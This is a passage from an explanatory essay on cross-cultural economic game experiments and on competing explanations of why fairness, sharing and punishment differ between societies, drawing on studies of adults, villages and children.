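- **Payoffs to cooperation (PC):** how far making a living depends on working with people outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga ranked at the bottom and Lamalera at the top, because no family can hunt whales alone.
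- **Aggregate market integration (AMI):** the average of three rankings, for how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household.

The field researchers made the rankings by discussing what each one should capture and then forming a line. Each compared the society they had studied with those of the people on either side, swapping places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that this was subjective. The researchers also already had their game results, which could have influenced them without their noticing. For political complexity, one of the three parts of AMI, an outside expert who had not seen the results made his own ranking, which agreed closely with Henrich's.

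The researchers next fitted a regression, a formula that comes as close as possible to the actual averages. With offers written as fractions of the stake, it was:

offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × PC + 0.012 × AMI

The Machiguenga had a PC of 1 and an AMI of 4.5, so their predicted offer is 0.261 + 0.021 + 0.054 = 0.336, or about 34 percent. Lamalera had a PC of 7 and an AMI of 9, which gives 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108 = 0.516, or about 52 percent. The same calculation for some of the other societies gives:

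| Society | PC | AMI | Predicted offer | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Achuar | 1 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Kazakhs | 2 | 9.25 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The formula correctly predicts higher offers in Lamalera than among the Machiguenga, but it predicts a gap of 18 points and the actual gap was 31. It also makes the same prediction for the Kazakhs and the Orma, because they had the same ranks, although their averages were eight points apart. The Achuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon offered 12 points more than predicted.

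The predictions also depend on the rankings, and at least one ranking changed. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the project, gave the Shona a 5 for payoffs to cooperation, while the 2005 table gives them a 1. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the predicted Shona offer from 49 to 40 percent, and the actual average was 44 percent.

Together the two predictors account for 47 percent of the variance (a measure of how spread out numbers are) among the societies' average offers. Henrich and colleagues also report that a player's group accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance among individual offers. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different variances.

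Suppose half the proposers in one village offer 20 coins out of 100 and half offer 50, while in a second village half offer 30 and half offer 60. The village averages are 35 and 45. If only the second village has a market, then having a market accounts for all the variance between the two averages. But a person's village would still be a poor predictor of their offer, because the two offers in each village differ by 30 coins while the averages differ by only 10. Village membership accounts for 10 percent of the variance among individuals.

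A society's cooperation and markets account for very roughly 6 percent of the variance among individual offers (the product of the two reported figures, 0.47 and 0.12). Most of the variation was between people in the same society, and the researchers could not explain it. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict offers, and within a society people who worked for wages mostly played like those who didn't. This makes it harder to say how markets would affect anyone's behaviour, which is a problem for the explanations in the next section.

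### The second round: purchased food, religion and community size

A second round of fieldwork replaced the line of researchers with a measure of market integration, the share of its calories that a household bought. Participants played dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), by Henrich and a larger team, reports the results for offers and covers 2,148 people in fifteen populations.

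Offers were larger where people bought more of their food. People who followed a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, also tended to offer more, though not on every measure. Larger communities punished more. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (2013), a review of this research, counts 24 different societies across the two rounds. It reports that the link with markets held when the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, community size and other factors.

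Since people in more market-integrated communities also gave more when nobody could punish them, Henrich's team argued that the players were following norms they had internalized. This is stronger evidence than high ultimatum offers, but players were generally anonymous only to each other, so a player might have been generous to impress the experimenter. The internalized norm could then be to treat strangers fairly, or something closer to not looking mean in front of guests.

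Later studies mostly support a link between exposure to markets and cooperation or generosity. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* (2020) reviews several of them. In one, a rural American community behaved more generously and trustingly than any of the small-scale societies in the sample. In another, the anthropologist David Tracer found weak support for the link.

*Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a donation game played by 501 people in 17 communities in north-western China, from small villages to large cities. People in small, stable communities gave more. The researchers had expected this because people who know one another have reputations to protect. If markets simply made people generous, city people should have given more, since they presumably buy more of their food than villagers do. This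 game differs from those in which people make offers to an anonymous partner, and donations may not draw on the same norms. Still, the result is a reason not to treat market integration as a general measure of how kind people are.

### Punishment, including punishment of the generous

In about half the societies in the first study, responders refused almost no offers, much as money-maximizers would. The study left open whether people everywhere will pay to punish unfairness. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) addressed this with experiments in fifteen populations. In every population, people were somewhat willing to pay to punish, and they became more willing as the division became more unequal. The amount they would pay differed greatly between populations, and populations that punished more also tended to give more.

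People in all fifteen populations showed some readiness to punish, but the amount depended on where they lived. Someone who accepts the machinery claim but rejects the content claim would expect roughly this result. However, finding a trait in fifteen populations doesn't show that it is an adaptation. People might learn to punish in every society because every society has cheats.

The anthropologist John Tooby, whose work with Leda Cosmides shaped Yudkowsky's argument, was wary for a different reason. According to The Psychologist, he told *Science* that he was reluctant to read too much into anonymous games. Ancestral people lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody, so they would rarely if ever have punished anyone anonymously, and selection could not have adapted them to do so. On this view, a player who pays to punish a stranger may be acting on feelings that evolved for dealing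 with neighbours. Tooby's point bears on why punishment evolved, but it does not explain the differences between populations, since all of them played anonymously.

Punishment does not always support generosity, either. In a public goods game with punishment, players see what everyone contributed, and each can then pay to reduce someone else's earnings, for example by giving up one coin to take away three. The natural target is a player who contributed nothing but still took a share. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran such games in 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some groups, players punished only those who had contributed little. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low ones, even though high contributions made money for everyone in the group, including the punishers. The researchers call this antisocial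 punishment. In some places, it cancelled the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise produced.

Unlike the villagers in the earlier projects, many of these players were university students in cities. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, a later chapter on the same experiments, contrasts two groups of students. Those in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich soon began to cooperate, while in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens a substantial number paid to punish people more generous than themselves. Student populations that play the ultimatum game similarly can evidently play very differently when the rules change.

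Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, such as norms against cheating on taxes. The economist Herbert Gintis, one of Henrich's co-authors, tried to link antisocial punishment to a lack of democracy, noting that six of the countries with the least of it scored well on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China is an exception, since it scores poorly on those measures but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

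The payments alone don't show why a player would punish a generous one. The punisher may want revenge on a high contributor they suspect of having punished them earlier, or may resent someone who makes everyone else look stingy. Players might also be enforcing a norm against showing off, as the Au and Gnau perhaps were when they refused large offers. Whatever the reason, a willingness to pay to punish is not enough to make people cooperate. Someone hoping to give an AI the mechanisms behind human fairness would also have to ask what behavior the AI had learned to punish.

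### Choices and motives

People in every society in the 2005 study departed in some way from pure self-interest. Even the Machiguenga, who gave least in the public goods games, contributed 22 percent on average, while the Aché contributed 65 percent. These group results don't rule out selfish individuals. Among the Machiguenga players, 38 percent gave nothing to the common fund. A third of University of Michigan students also gave nothing in a matching experiment, although their average contribution was much higher, at 43 percent.

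Players who are not purely selfish may still lack a general wish to be fair. The Orma immediately recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local collection for something like a school or a road, and named it "the harambee game". Richer households are expected to give more in a harambee. Richer Orma did contribute more in the public goods game, but they did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which nobody associated with a harambee. They seem to have been applying a rule specific to harambees. A player in Lamalera who divides the stake equally may likewise be following the custom for sharing whales, and might treat a stranger quite differently where no such custom applied.

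Henrich and colleagues argue that people came to live in so many environments and kinds of society that selection favoured a capacity to learn the preferences that suit the local one. They think a child who grows up with a norm, such as treating strangers equitably, comes to value it for its own sake. So although their results count against a universal idea of a fair share, they also accept that learning norms depends on inherited machinery. Their games could not test this claim directly, because every player was human. A direct test would put a different kind of learner in a familiar society, such as an AI raised by a kind family.

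The games also don't measure most of what players feel. Brain scans of students link refusals to activity in the insula, a region involved in emotion, but the field researchers recorded only what players did with the money and, in some places, what they said afterwards. Two responders who both accept 15 percent look the same in the results, even if their reasons differ. One might accept because she thinks drawing that role was bad luck, while the other might think the proposer is a thief but need the money too badly to refuse.

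## Competing explanations of the differences between societies

The games leave open why villagers in Lamalera and the Machiguenga of Peru divide money so differently. Each community may have taught its children a different rule. Or perhaps people anywhere would share as the Lamalera do if they had to hunt whales for a living. There are four main explanations:

| Explanation | Why societies differ | What it predicts |
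|---|---|---|
| Transmitted norms | People learn different rules from those around them | Neighbours in the same conditions can differ, and a rule can outlive the conditions that suited it |
| Evoked responses | The same evolved mind meets different conditions | Groups in the same conditions play alike whatever their ancestry, and people who move change how they play |
| Misplaced reciprocity | Players treat an anonymous partner as someone they may meet again, and daily life makes that seem likelier in some places | People give even when nobody can repay them, and give most where they often deal with the same non-relatives |
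| A familiar situation | The game reminds players of different local customs | The same people play differently in games that resemble different customs |

Two of these can work together. A player who treats the game as a familiar custom probably learned the custom from other people.

### Culture-gene coevolution

Henrich and colleagues favour transmitted norms as the explanation. They base this on culture-gene coevolution, the theory that genes and culture are both inherited information and that each affects how the other evolves. The usual example is that once people kept dairy herds, genes that let adults digest milk became more useful and spread.

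The theory's account of fairness starts from the idea that a group can solve the same problem in several stable ways. Suppose a landowner and a landless farmer work a field together and each claims part of a harvest of 100 baskets. Each gets what they claimed if the claims add up to 100 or less; otherwise they quarrel and the harvest rots. In a village where everyone claims 50, an owner who claims 60 gets nothing and an owner who claims 40 gets only 40, so nobody gains by breaking the rule alone. In another village, owners claim 70 and landless farmers claim 30. This is stable too, because a landless farmer who claims 50 gets nothing. The villages can keep their different rules even if their people and soil are the same.

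As human groups spread to places as different as the swamps of New Guinea and the Siberian Arctic, they would have settled on different rules, and a child could be born under any of them. Someone raised in the first village who moved to the second, had no land there, and still claimed half the crop would lose every harvest. Selection would therefore have favoured people who could easily learn the local rule from others over people born with one fixed rule.

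Henrich and colleagues think people also internalize the local rule, much as they come to like the local food, so they follow it even in an anonymous game.

This last step needs the most defence, since a calculating farmer could follow the rule only when it benefited them. In *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that simply wanting to do what others do may save people the effort of working out each decision and may keep them following rules that others enforce. A farmer who never considers cheating won't get caught by wrongly assuming that no one is watching.

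The theory depends on its claim about machinery, but that machinery might not be specifically moral. Norenzayan, in *Evolution and Transmitted Culture*, describes two learning biases that selection may have favoured: copying what most of the group does, and copying successful or prestigious people. A child could use both to learn a non-moral skill, such as building a canoe.

### Evoked culture and food sharing

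Tooby and Cosmides illustrated evoked culture with food sharing. As Norenzayan retells the example, people whose success in hunting or foraging varies a lot from day to day have strong norms of equal sharing and punish hoarding. These norms are weaker where the food supply is steady. On this account, the same food-sharing mechanism produces both patterns.

Pooling food can reduce the risk of going without when supplies are unpredictable. Suppose a hunter has a one-in-four chance each day of bringing home 8 kilograms of meat. He averages 2 kilograms a day but has no meat on 75 percent of days. If eight such hunters pool their catch, and their luck is independent, each still averages 2 kilograms, but the group has no meat on only (3/4)⁸, or about 10 percent, of days. Eight gatherers who each bring home 2 kilograms every day gain nothing by pooling. A mind that favoured sharing when it noticed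 unpredictable supplies would do well in both situations without being taught which rule to adopt.

Evolutionary psychologists can therefore expect a great deal of cultural variety. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, reject the idea that the more evolution explains, the less culture can. They give an example that doesn't fit neatly into either transmitted or evoked culture. People in Japan sit closer to the ground than Europeans because their chairs are lower. They are responding to surroundings that other people made, rather than learning from other sitters.

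People build markets, and then everyone who lives near one has to deal with strangers. The link between average offers and a society's markets and cooperative work, described in the previous section, therefore fits both explanations. Market life might evoke fairness towards strangers, or people in market societies might teach it.

The fieldworkers failed to predict offers from individual traits. Henrich and Smith (2005) reasoned that if people were responding to their own circumstances, wealth, household size, age and sex should help to predict their decisions. The failure counts against a theory in which each person adjusts to their own situation. It is weaker evidence against evoked culture, because people may be responding to conditions they all share. Unpredictable hunting, for example, affects everyone in a camp, rich or poor.

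### Misplaced reciprocity and partner choice

Tooby's point that ancestral people rarely dealt with anyone anonymously could explain generosity as well as punishment. A mind adapted to a world where people often returned kindnesses might keep expecting a return even after an experimenter explains that none is possible.

Selection could favour people who are generous to strangers even when they think they will probably never meet again, because missing a friendship is a bigger loss than wasting a gift. Suppose a gift costs 10 coins and starts a friendship worth 60 if the two people meet again. Giving is then profitable on average if the chance of meeting again is above one in six. Someone who is 70 percent sure of never seeing the stranger again should still give, because a 30 percent chance of 60 coins is worth 18 coins, more than the 10 spent.

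Misplaced reciprocity may explain why players in so many places gave something. But a habit that is the same everywhere doesn't explain why they gave different amounts, unless people also differ in how much they expect a favour to be returned. The Machiguenga, who seldom work with anyone outside the family, might expect little. Those expectations could come from experience or from teaching, so misplaced reciprocity needs one of the other explanations to account for the differences.

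Some evolutionary theorists trace fairness to partner choice, or competition to be chosen as a partner. Suppose two people can each catch 40 fish alone and 100 together. If one demands 60 of the 100, the other can look for somebody who will accept 50, while anyone who gives away 60 gets less than she could. When equally good partners are plentiful, both end up with about half. But if one could catch 60 alone and the other 30, the better fisher can insist on a larger share. Selection would then favour people who feel that shares should reflect what each person contributes.

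On this account, people everywhere have much the same sense of fairness but differ in how they see the facts, such as who earned the money or whom it belongs to. The Machiguenga responders who saw their role as bad luck may have thought of the money as the proposer's. However, the Aché offered far more than the Machiguenga, even though the experimenters told the Aché that the money was for the proposer and the Machiguenga that it was for the pair. Players may have had their own ideas about whose money it was, but nobody measured these.

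### Which custom does the game resemble?

The Orma, who treated the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local levy, are the clearest case in the fifteen-society study of players applying a particular custom. Wealth affected what they gave in that game but not in the ultimatum game, which counts against the idea that they bring a fixed amount of generosity to every game. The case also suggests that the behavior is culturally transmitted, because someone who had never lived among the Orma would not associate the game with that levy.

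The same influence affects students. Henrich and colleagues describe experiments in which players gave less to a common fund when the researchers presented it as a joint investment rather than a contribution to a social event, though the payoffs were identical. People from different places also respond to different cues. In another experiment, reducing anonymity made Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, very cooperative but had no effect on Canadians.

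People could also have general dispositions. In the six societies that played both games, average ultimatum offers and average public goods contributions tended to rise together (correlation 0.79), but with so few societies this could be chance (p = 0.06). In a later defence of their work, members of the same team cited a finding that public goods contributions were uncorrelated with ultimatum offers. They may have meant a different comparison, such as one between individuals, but the evidence for a general disposition is weak.

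### Neighbours who play differently

Neighbouring groups make a better test than distant ones because they have more in common. Patton, one of the fieldworkers, ran the ultimatum game in Conambo, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. The 14 Achuar proposers offered 43 percent on average, and the 15 Quichua proposers offered 25 percent. Patton paired players at random across the two groups, so proposers from both faced the same risk of refusal.

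The regression from the previous section predicts offers of 31 percent for both groups, because their rankings for cooperation and markets were almost the same. The measured conditions therefore don't explain the 18-point gap between their actual offers. Greater fear of refusal among the Achuar does not seem to explain it either, because even Henrich and colleagues' most pessimistic estimate of the offer that would earn an Achuar proposer the most was about 30 percent, well below what the Achuar offered. The comparison favours transmission, but two groups in one village can still live differently. If the Achuar relied more on allies outside the family, for instance, an evoked response could produce the same gap.

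The Chilean comparison is weaker. Mapuche farmers and the non-Mapuche townspeople they call Huinca have lived side by side and intermarried for over a century. In a public goods game with the same experimenters and rules, the Mapuche contributed about a third of their money and the Huinca 58 percent. But each group had only 12 players, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The groups' living conditions also differ. The Mapuche live in scattered farmhouses and have strict rules about approaching someone else's home, while the Huinca live in town, so transmission and evoked culture both fit the result.

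Evidence from the Hadza of Tanzania supports the explanation based on local conditions. One camp was three times the size of the next largest. Its members offered 40 percent on average in the ultimatum game, compared with 27 percent in the four smaller camps, and camp size was the best predictor of offers. Hadza camps are temporary and people move between them freely, so a camp has little time to develop its own tradition. People seem to have adjusted their offers to the camp they were living in.

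Caution may explain part of the adjustment. Responders in the big camp refused 4 of the 5 offers of 20% or less, while those in the small camps refused only 5 of 16 such offers. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because men gave more in larger camps in the dictator game, where offers can't be refused. Nobody has a good explanation for why only men's offers rose with camp size in that game and only women's did in the ultimatum game. Misplaced reciprocity doesn't obviously fit either, since a random partner in a large, shifting camp is less likely to return a favour. A transmitted norm could still be involved if all Hadza learn that sharing matters more when more people are around.

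Several other pairs of groups behaved alike, although a simple theory of separate traditions predicts that they would differ. The Torguuds and Kazakhs of Mongolia, who herd in the same region but have very different cultures and histories, offered 35 and 36 percent. With ten pairs of players in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. In Papua New Guinea, the Au and Gnau speak mutually unintelligible languages, yet people in both groups made offers above half and refused such offers. Similar conditions may have led to similar play, or the two villages may share a tradition, since people throughout Melanesia commonly seek status by giving gifts.

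Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers and herders made similar offers, but the farmers refused 5 of 20 and the herders 1 of 20. People often switch between farming and herding during their lives, so if the difference is real, it is hard to see how norms fixed in childhood could explain it. Adults who take up farming might respond to new conditions or adopt the standards of other farmers.

### Do villages of one people differ just as much?

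Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, objected that researchers had mostly sampled one population from each society, so they couldn't tell differences between cultures from differences between villages. They studied 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of India, using a public goods game played for money and another game played with salt. They argued that cooperation varied about as much among these villages as it had among different societies, and that local circumstances drove the variation.

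Two years later, Lamba and Mace (2013) pointed out in *The evolution of fairness* that researchers widely assume, without having tested it, that people's ideas of fairness are cultural norms. They define a fairness norm as a culturally transmitted equilibrium, much like the stable village rules in the harvest example. To meet this definition, villagers must have learned the rule from one another and the two sides of a bargain must expect the same thing, so a difference between averages is not enough to show a norm.

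Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, replied that they had sampled more than one community at 8 of their 15 sites in the first round and at 11 of 16 in the second. They also disputed the numbers. Differences between Pahari Korwa villages accounted for 4 percent of the variance in contributions of money, while differences between societies had accounted for 12 percent of the variance in ultimatum offers. For the second round, they divided the variance into a part between sites and a part between communities at the same site:

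| Measure | Between sites | Between communities at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum game offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Lowest offer a responder would accept | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer a third party would leave unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

The rest of the variation was among people in the same community. Sites clearly mattered more than communities within them, and mattered most for what people would refuse or punish.

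But villages of one people can differ more than this table suggests. In a longer version of the reply, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) report that village differences among the Tsimane of Bolivia accounted for 13 percent of the variance in ultimatum offers and 27 percent in public goods contributions. The first figure is close to the 12 percent between whole societies in the first round. Distance from the nearest market town didn't explain the Tsimane differences. The differences are larger among the Agta, who forage in the Philippines. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that differences between 18 camps accounted for 42.9 percent of the variance in how much rice people kept for themselves. People kept all their rice in one camp and an average of 27 percent in another. Camps with stable membership shared more, which is what we would expect if people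 give where they expect to meet again.

These percentages come from different games and depend on how much individuals within a community vary, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, Lamba and Mace's warning against mistaking differences between villages for differences between societies holds up better than their claim that the two are about the same size.

Lamba and Mace's case for particular local causes is also doubtful. According to the longer reply, they tried dozens of variables. Age and the number of guests invited to a festival were associated with contributions of money, while the number of adult sisters and the size of the village were associated with play in the salt game. If someone tests 40 irrelevant variables, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on each, about two will look important by luck. Luck is more plausible here because different variables mattered in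 the two games.

Henrich and colleagues answered that norms depend on context, so people could well have different norms for salt and money. They also said that a group's norms may evolve to suit its environment, in which case norms would be associated with the environment when researchers compare groups but not when they compare individuals in the same group. These replies are reasonable, but they make the transmission explanation much harder to refute, because differences that track local conditions and differences between two games no longer count against it. The explanation is easier to test when conditions change and researchers can see whether the norm changes too.

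### What happens when people move or conditions change

Norenzayan describes an ideal experiment proposed by the theorists Richerson and Boyd. Researchers would move some Inuit to the forests of Paraguay and some Aché to Greenland, then see whom each group came to resemble. If the differences are evoked, the Aché in Greenland should become more like the Inuit. If they are transmitted, the Aché should remain like their relatives in Paraguay, and might soon die because they lack Arctic skills. Nobody will run this experiment, but migration and economic change provide rough versions of it.

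One explanation of the culture of honour in the southern United States starts with herding. Herds are easy to steal, so a herder benefits from a reputation for answering insults with force. Scotch-Irish herders settled much of the South, while farmers settled most of the North. Norenzayan writes that honour still matters in industrial Houston, where people no longer herd, and he thinks social transmission best explains this. He suggests a common sequence in which local conditions evoke a response and people then pass it on after the conditions have gone. If so, local conditions can explain how a norm began, and transmission can explain why it persists.

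Norenzayan also cites a comparison of life satisfaction in Europe and the United States. Average satisfaction differs among European countries, and Americans with ancestors from those countries show smaller differences in the same order, even after generations in the United States. This suggests that some traits persist in migrant families, but life satisfaction is not a moral norm, and the migrants may already have differed from the people who stayed.

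In the 1980s, a land reform in Zimbabwe moved some Shona farmers into new villages, where they had fewer relatives. Resettled villagers later offered 45 percent in the ultimatum game, while people in traditional villages offered 41 percent. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* re-examines games with 234 villagers, using a model in which players dislike any division they consider unfair, and finds more fair play among the resettled villagers. Something about the resettled villages apparently raised offers, which counts against the idea that norms stay fixed whatever happens. The new villagers might have developed norms for living among strangers, or people who were already inclined to share might have been readier to move.

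The best evidence of a sharing rule that persisted after the conditions behind it changed comes from the Derung, who live along a river in south-western China. When several households upstream farm a plot together, they traditionally divide the harvest equally by household, even if one household sent more workers. People downstream, who had little contact with them, divided it by worker. Between 2002 and 2005, a government contract turned 97 percent of the farmland in the Derung township back into forest, and new roads later connected the upstream village to markets. Land and labour became more valuable, so a household that contributes more of them now loses a good deal under equal division.

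Yan and colleagues found that the upstream farmers mostly kept the old rule. They then ran an ultimatum game about dividing 50 *jin* (25 kilograms) of rice from a shared field. In one version, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's household one, but most proposers still offered half. Yet 52 of the 72 players asked afterwards said the best division was according to labour, and 51 correctly guessed that most other villagers would agree. Of the 20 responders, 19 would have accepted about a third of the rice.

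So the players were not keeping to the rule because they thought it best, or because they wrongly believed that others did. Few villagers expected anyone to be upset by a different proposal. Eight proposers preferred division by labour and expected others to prefer it too, but gave half anyway. All eight said they were following tradition, and one explained, "When we do things, we do what we have always been doing."

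Partner choice fits the Derung's stated view that shares should reflect work, but not what they did. An evolved sense of fairness may have shaped their opinions while a transmitted rule determined how they divided the rice. Their stated reasons might not be their real ones, and the old rule might yet fade, because the roads and the forest contract are recent. But an unlearned response to current conditions would be unlikely to produce equal shares per household upstream and equal shares per worker downstream.

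The case also complicates the explanation that people internalize norms. The farmers follow the rule without being watched, as people do with an internalized norm, but many would replace it if they could choose for the whole village. They may have internalized a wish to do what the Derung do rather than a belief that households deserve equal shares.

### How much of the variation is transmitted?

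In the second round of games, differences between communities, whatever their cause, accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance in ultimatum offers, 15 percent in dictator offers, and about 41 percent in the lowest offer that a third party would leave unpunished. Differences in the norms that groups teach their members can therefore explain at most these shares of the variance. People in the same village may also learn different things from different neighbours, but that would be a difference between individuals.

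No one has divided those amounts into transmitted and evoked parts, and a single division may not be possible. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* describes games with 720 people in 36 villages. The researchers grouped the villages by how commonly women move away from the community they grew up in. A village may inherit its marriage customs from earlier generations, while how people treat their neighbours may be an evoked response to whether most of those neighbours are relatives. If villagers with different customs play differently as a result, both explanations are partly right.

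Transmission very probably explains some of the variation, since it is the best explanation of the Derung harvest rule and the most natural one for Conambo. The Hadza and Agta results make it unlikely to explain all of it. If most of the variation were evoked, a looser version of the content claim could survive. Ruling that out would require showing that people with the same inheritance and the same conditions learned different norms. The closest evidence from the field games is a comparison of 29 proposers in one Ecuadorian village.

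## Studies of children and twins

Adults who play economic games have already had decades of both teaching and exposure to local conditions. By studying children, researchers can watch the differences between societies appear. If people learn how much to share from those around them, young children in different societies should behave much alike, and older children should behave more like the adults of their own society. If genes instead fixed how much to share at the same level for everyone, children might still change as they grew up, but in the same direction everywhere.

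The test is imperfect because older children could also diverge by responding, without being taught, to conditions that hardly affect a four-year-old, such as dealing with strangers at a market. Studies that change what children hear about a norm are therefore especially useful.

### Sharing that costs something

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, along with 120 adults from five of them. The societies included Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia and city dwellers in Los Angeles. Each child sat opposite another child and chose between two trays of food. In one version, the child could take two treats and leave the other child none, or each child could get one. In the other version, the child got one treat either way and decided only whether the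 other child got one too.

In all six societies, children became more generous with age when they could share without giving anything up, and the societies differed little. When sharing meant giving something up, children in every society became less willing to share as they approached middle childhood, which begins at about six. After that the societies diverged, as older children behaved more like the adults in their own society.

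Culture-gene coevolution predicts this contrast between sharing that requires a sacrifice and sharing that doesn't, because a community most needs a norm where people must give something up to behave well. But some of the samples were small, with 22 children from the Martu of Australia and 35 from the Aka. The children could also see their partners, so some may have shared in the hope of getting something back.

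Young children don't always start out alike, either. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes a study in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups could share six or seven pieces of food with an experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common response was to keep everything. Cultural differences may therefore begin earlier than House's team found. These differences could still be learned, since children have already been learning for three years by the age of three.

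Children may also know a norm long before they follow it. House and colleagues cite an American study in which three- and four-year-olds said that they and others should share equally, but children in the study didn't do so until they were about seven or eight. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 in five societies, and according to Duke University's account, the children often knew the right thing to do before they did it consistently. The change in middle childhood may thus have less to do with learning the rule than with becoming willing to give something up to follow it.

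### Telling children what is right

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), a second study led by House, tested this willingness more directly. In eight societies, 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults faced the same costly choice, but this time the other person was absent and anonymous. Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult discussing the two options. In the neutral version, the adult said that both were okay. In the generous version, the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, and in the selfish version the adult said the reverse. All the adults and some of the children saw the neutral version, while other children, in six of the societies, saw the generous or the selfish one. After choosing, adults in seven of the societies watched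 the generous and selfish versions and said which was more correct.

After the neutral video, 54 percent of the American adults shared, compared with 20 percent of the Shuar of Ecuador and 20 percent of the Hadza of Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they judged the generous video more correct and, regardless of their own judgment, if other people in their society tended to judge it so. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight and clearly resembled them from about ten.

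The videos, in which an adult spoke a few sentences, had a large effect on whether children shared their own rewards. The researchers give their estimates in log-odds. Converted to percentages, these mean that if 30 percent of a group of children would share after the neutral video, about 65 percent would share after the generous one and about 14 percent after the selfish one. Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, neither genes nor living conditions can explain the difference.

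Responses to the videos developed similarly across the six societies. A statistical model with a single course of development for all six predicted the choices better than one with a separate course for each. In four of the societies, children responded reliably from about age six or seven, and the effect of the generous video grew somewhat after that, though the evidence for this growth was modest. The effect of the selfish video changed little with age.

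In Berlin and Phoenix, even four-year-olds responded to the videos, although after the neutral video they did not yet share as local adults did. House and colleagues suggest that these children may have taken the adult's words to mean that adults wanted them to act that way. The same could be true of older children, since an experimenter was running the task. A child who shares to please an adult has learned something closer to how to win approval than to a moral norm.

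Children can learn a norm without being told it outright. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports that children changed their behavior after inferring a local norm from brief exposure to it. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) compared how adults from two neighbouring peoples in the Congo Basin remembered learning to share. They found that Bandongo adults mostly recalled being instructed, while BaYaka adults mostly recalled watching and imitating.

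### Getting less and getting more

Some reactions to unfairness are much more widespread than others. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between two children, and one of them could accept or refuse the division. If that child refused, neither got anything. Some of the deciding children were offered one treat while the other child was offered four, and others were offered four while the other child was offered one. The researchers checked whether children refused these unequal divisions more often than divisions of one treat each.

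In all seven societies, children came to refuse a split that gave them less than the other child. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, and Mexican children by about ten. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to refuse a split that gave them more, and they did so several years later.

A child who gives up one treat to stop another child from getting four may be upholding fairness, or may just dislike falling behind a rival. Rivalry is a harder explanation to apply when a child gives up four treats to avoid being ahead, and the choice isn't generous, because the other child loses a treat too. The child seems more likely to be following a norm of equality or trying to appear fair. Blake's team note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have spread such a norm. The few Machiguenga who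 offered half in the ultimatum game had also had unusual contact with Westerners. In both cases, Western influence is a plausible but untested explanation.

Blake and colleagues tested children in seven societies, but no foragers, herders or people who live by small-scale gardening. Adults in several societies that live in these ways almost never refused low offers in the ultimatum game. A dislike of getting less than others might be weaker in the places the study left out. Or it might be common in children there but fade with age where adults regard a small share as bad luck.

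Punishing unfairness and forgiving accidents may also be universal reactions. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) studied 535 children aged 5 to 15 from communities in six countries and found that they would sacrifice something of their own to punish someone who shared unfairly with somebody else. Amir's team found that children and adults in all five of the societies they studied agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. On fairness and trust, however, children's behaviour gradually moved towards local adult norms. According to Boston College's account of the study, the younger children tended to be self-interested.

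These results fit poorly with the claim that people inherit all the content of their morality, because some important content varies. They are compatible with a narrower claim that people inherit a few reactions, such as resentment at getting less, and learn most of the rest. But if a reaction appears in every society studied, that might also be because every society teaches it.

### Do people inherit a psychology for norms?

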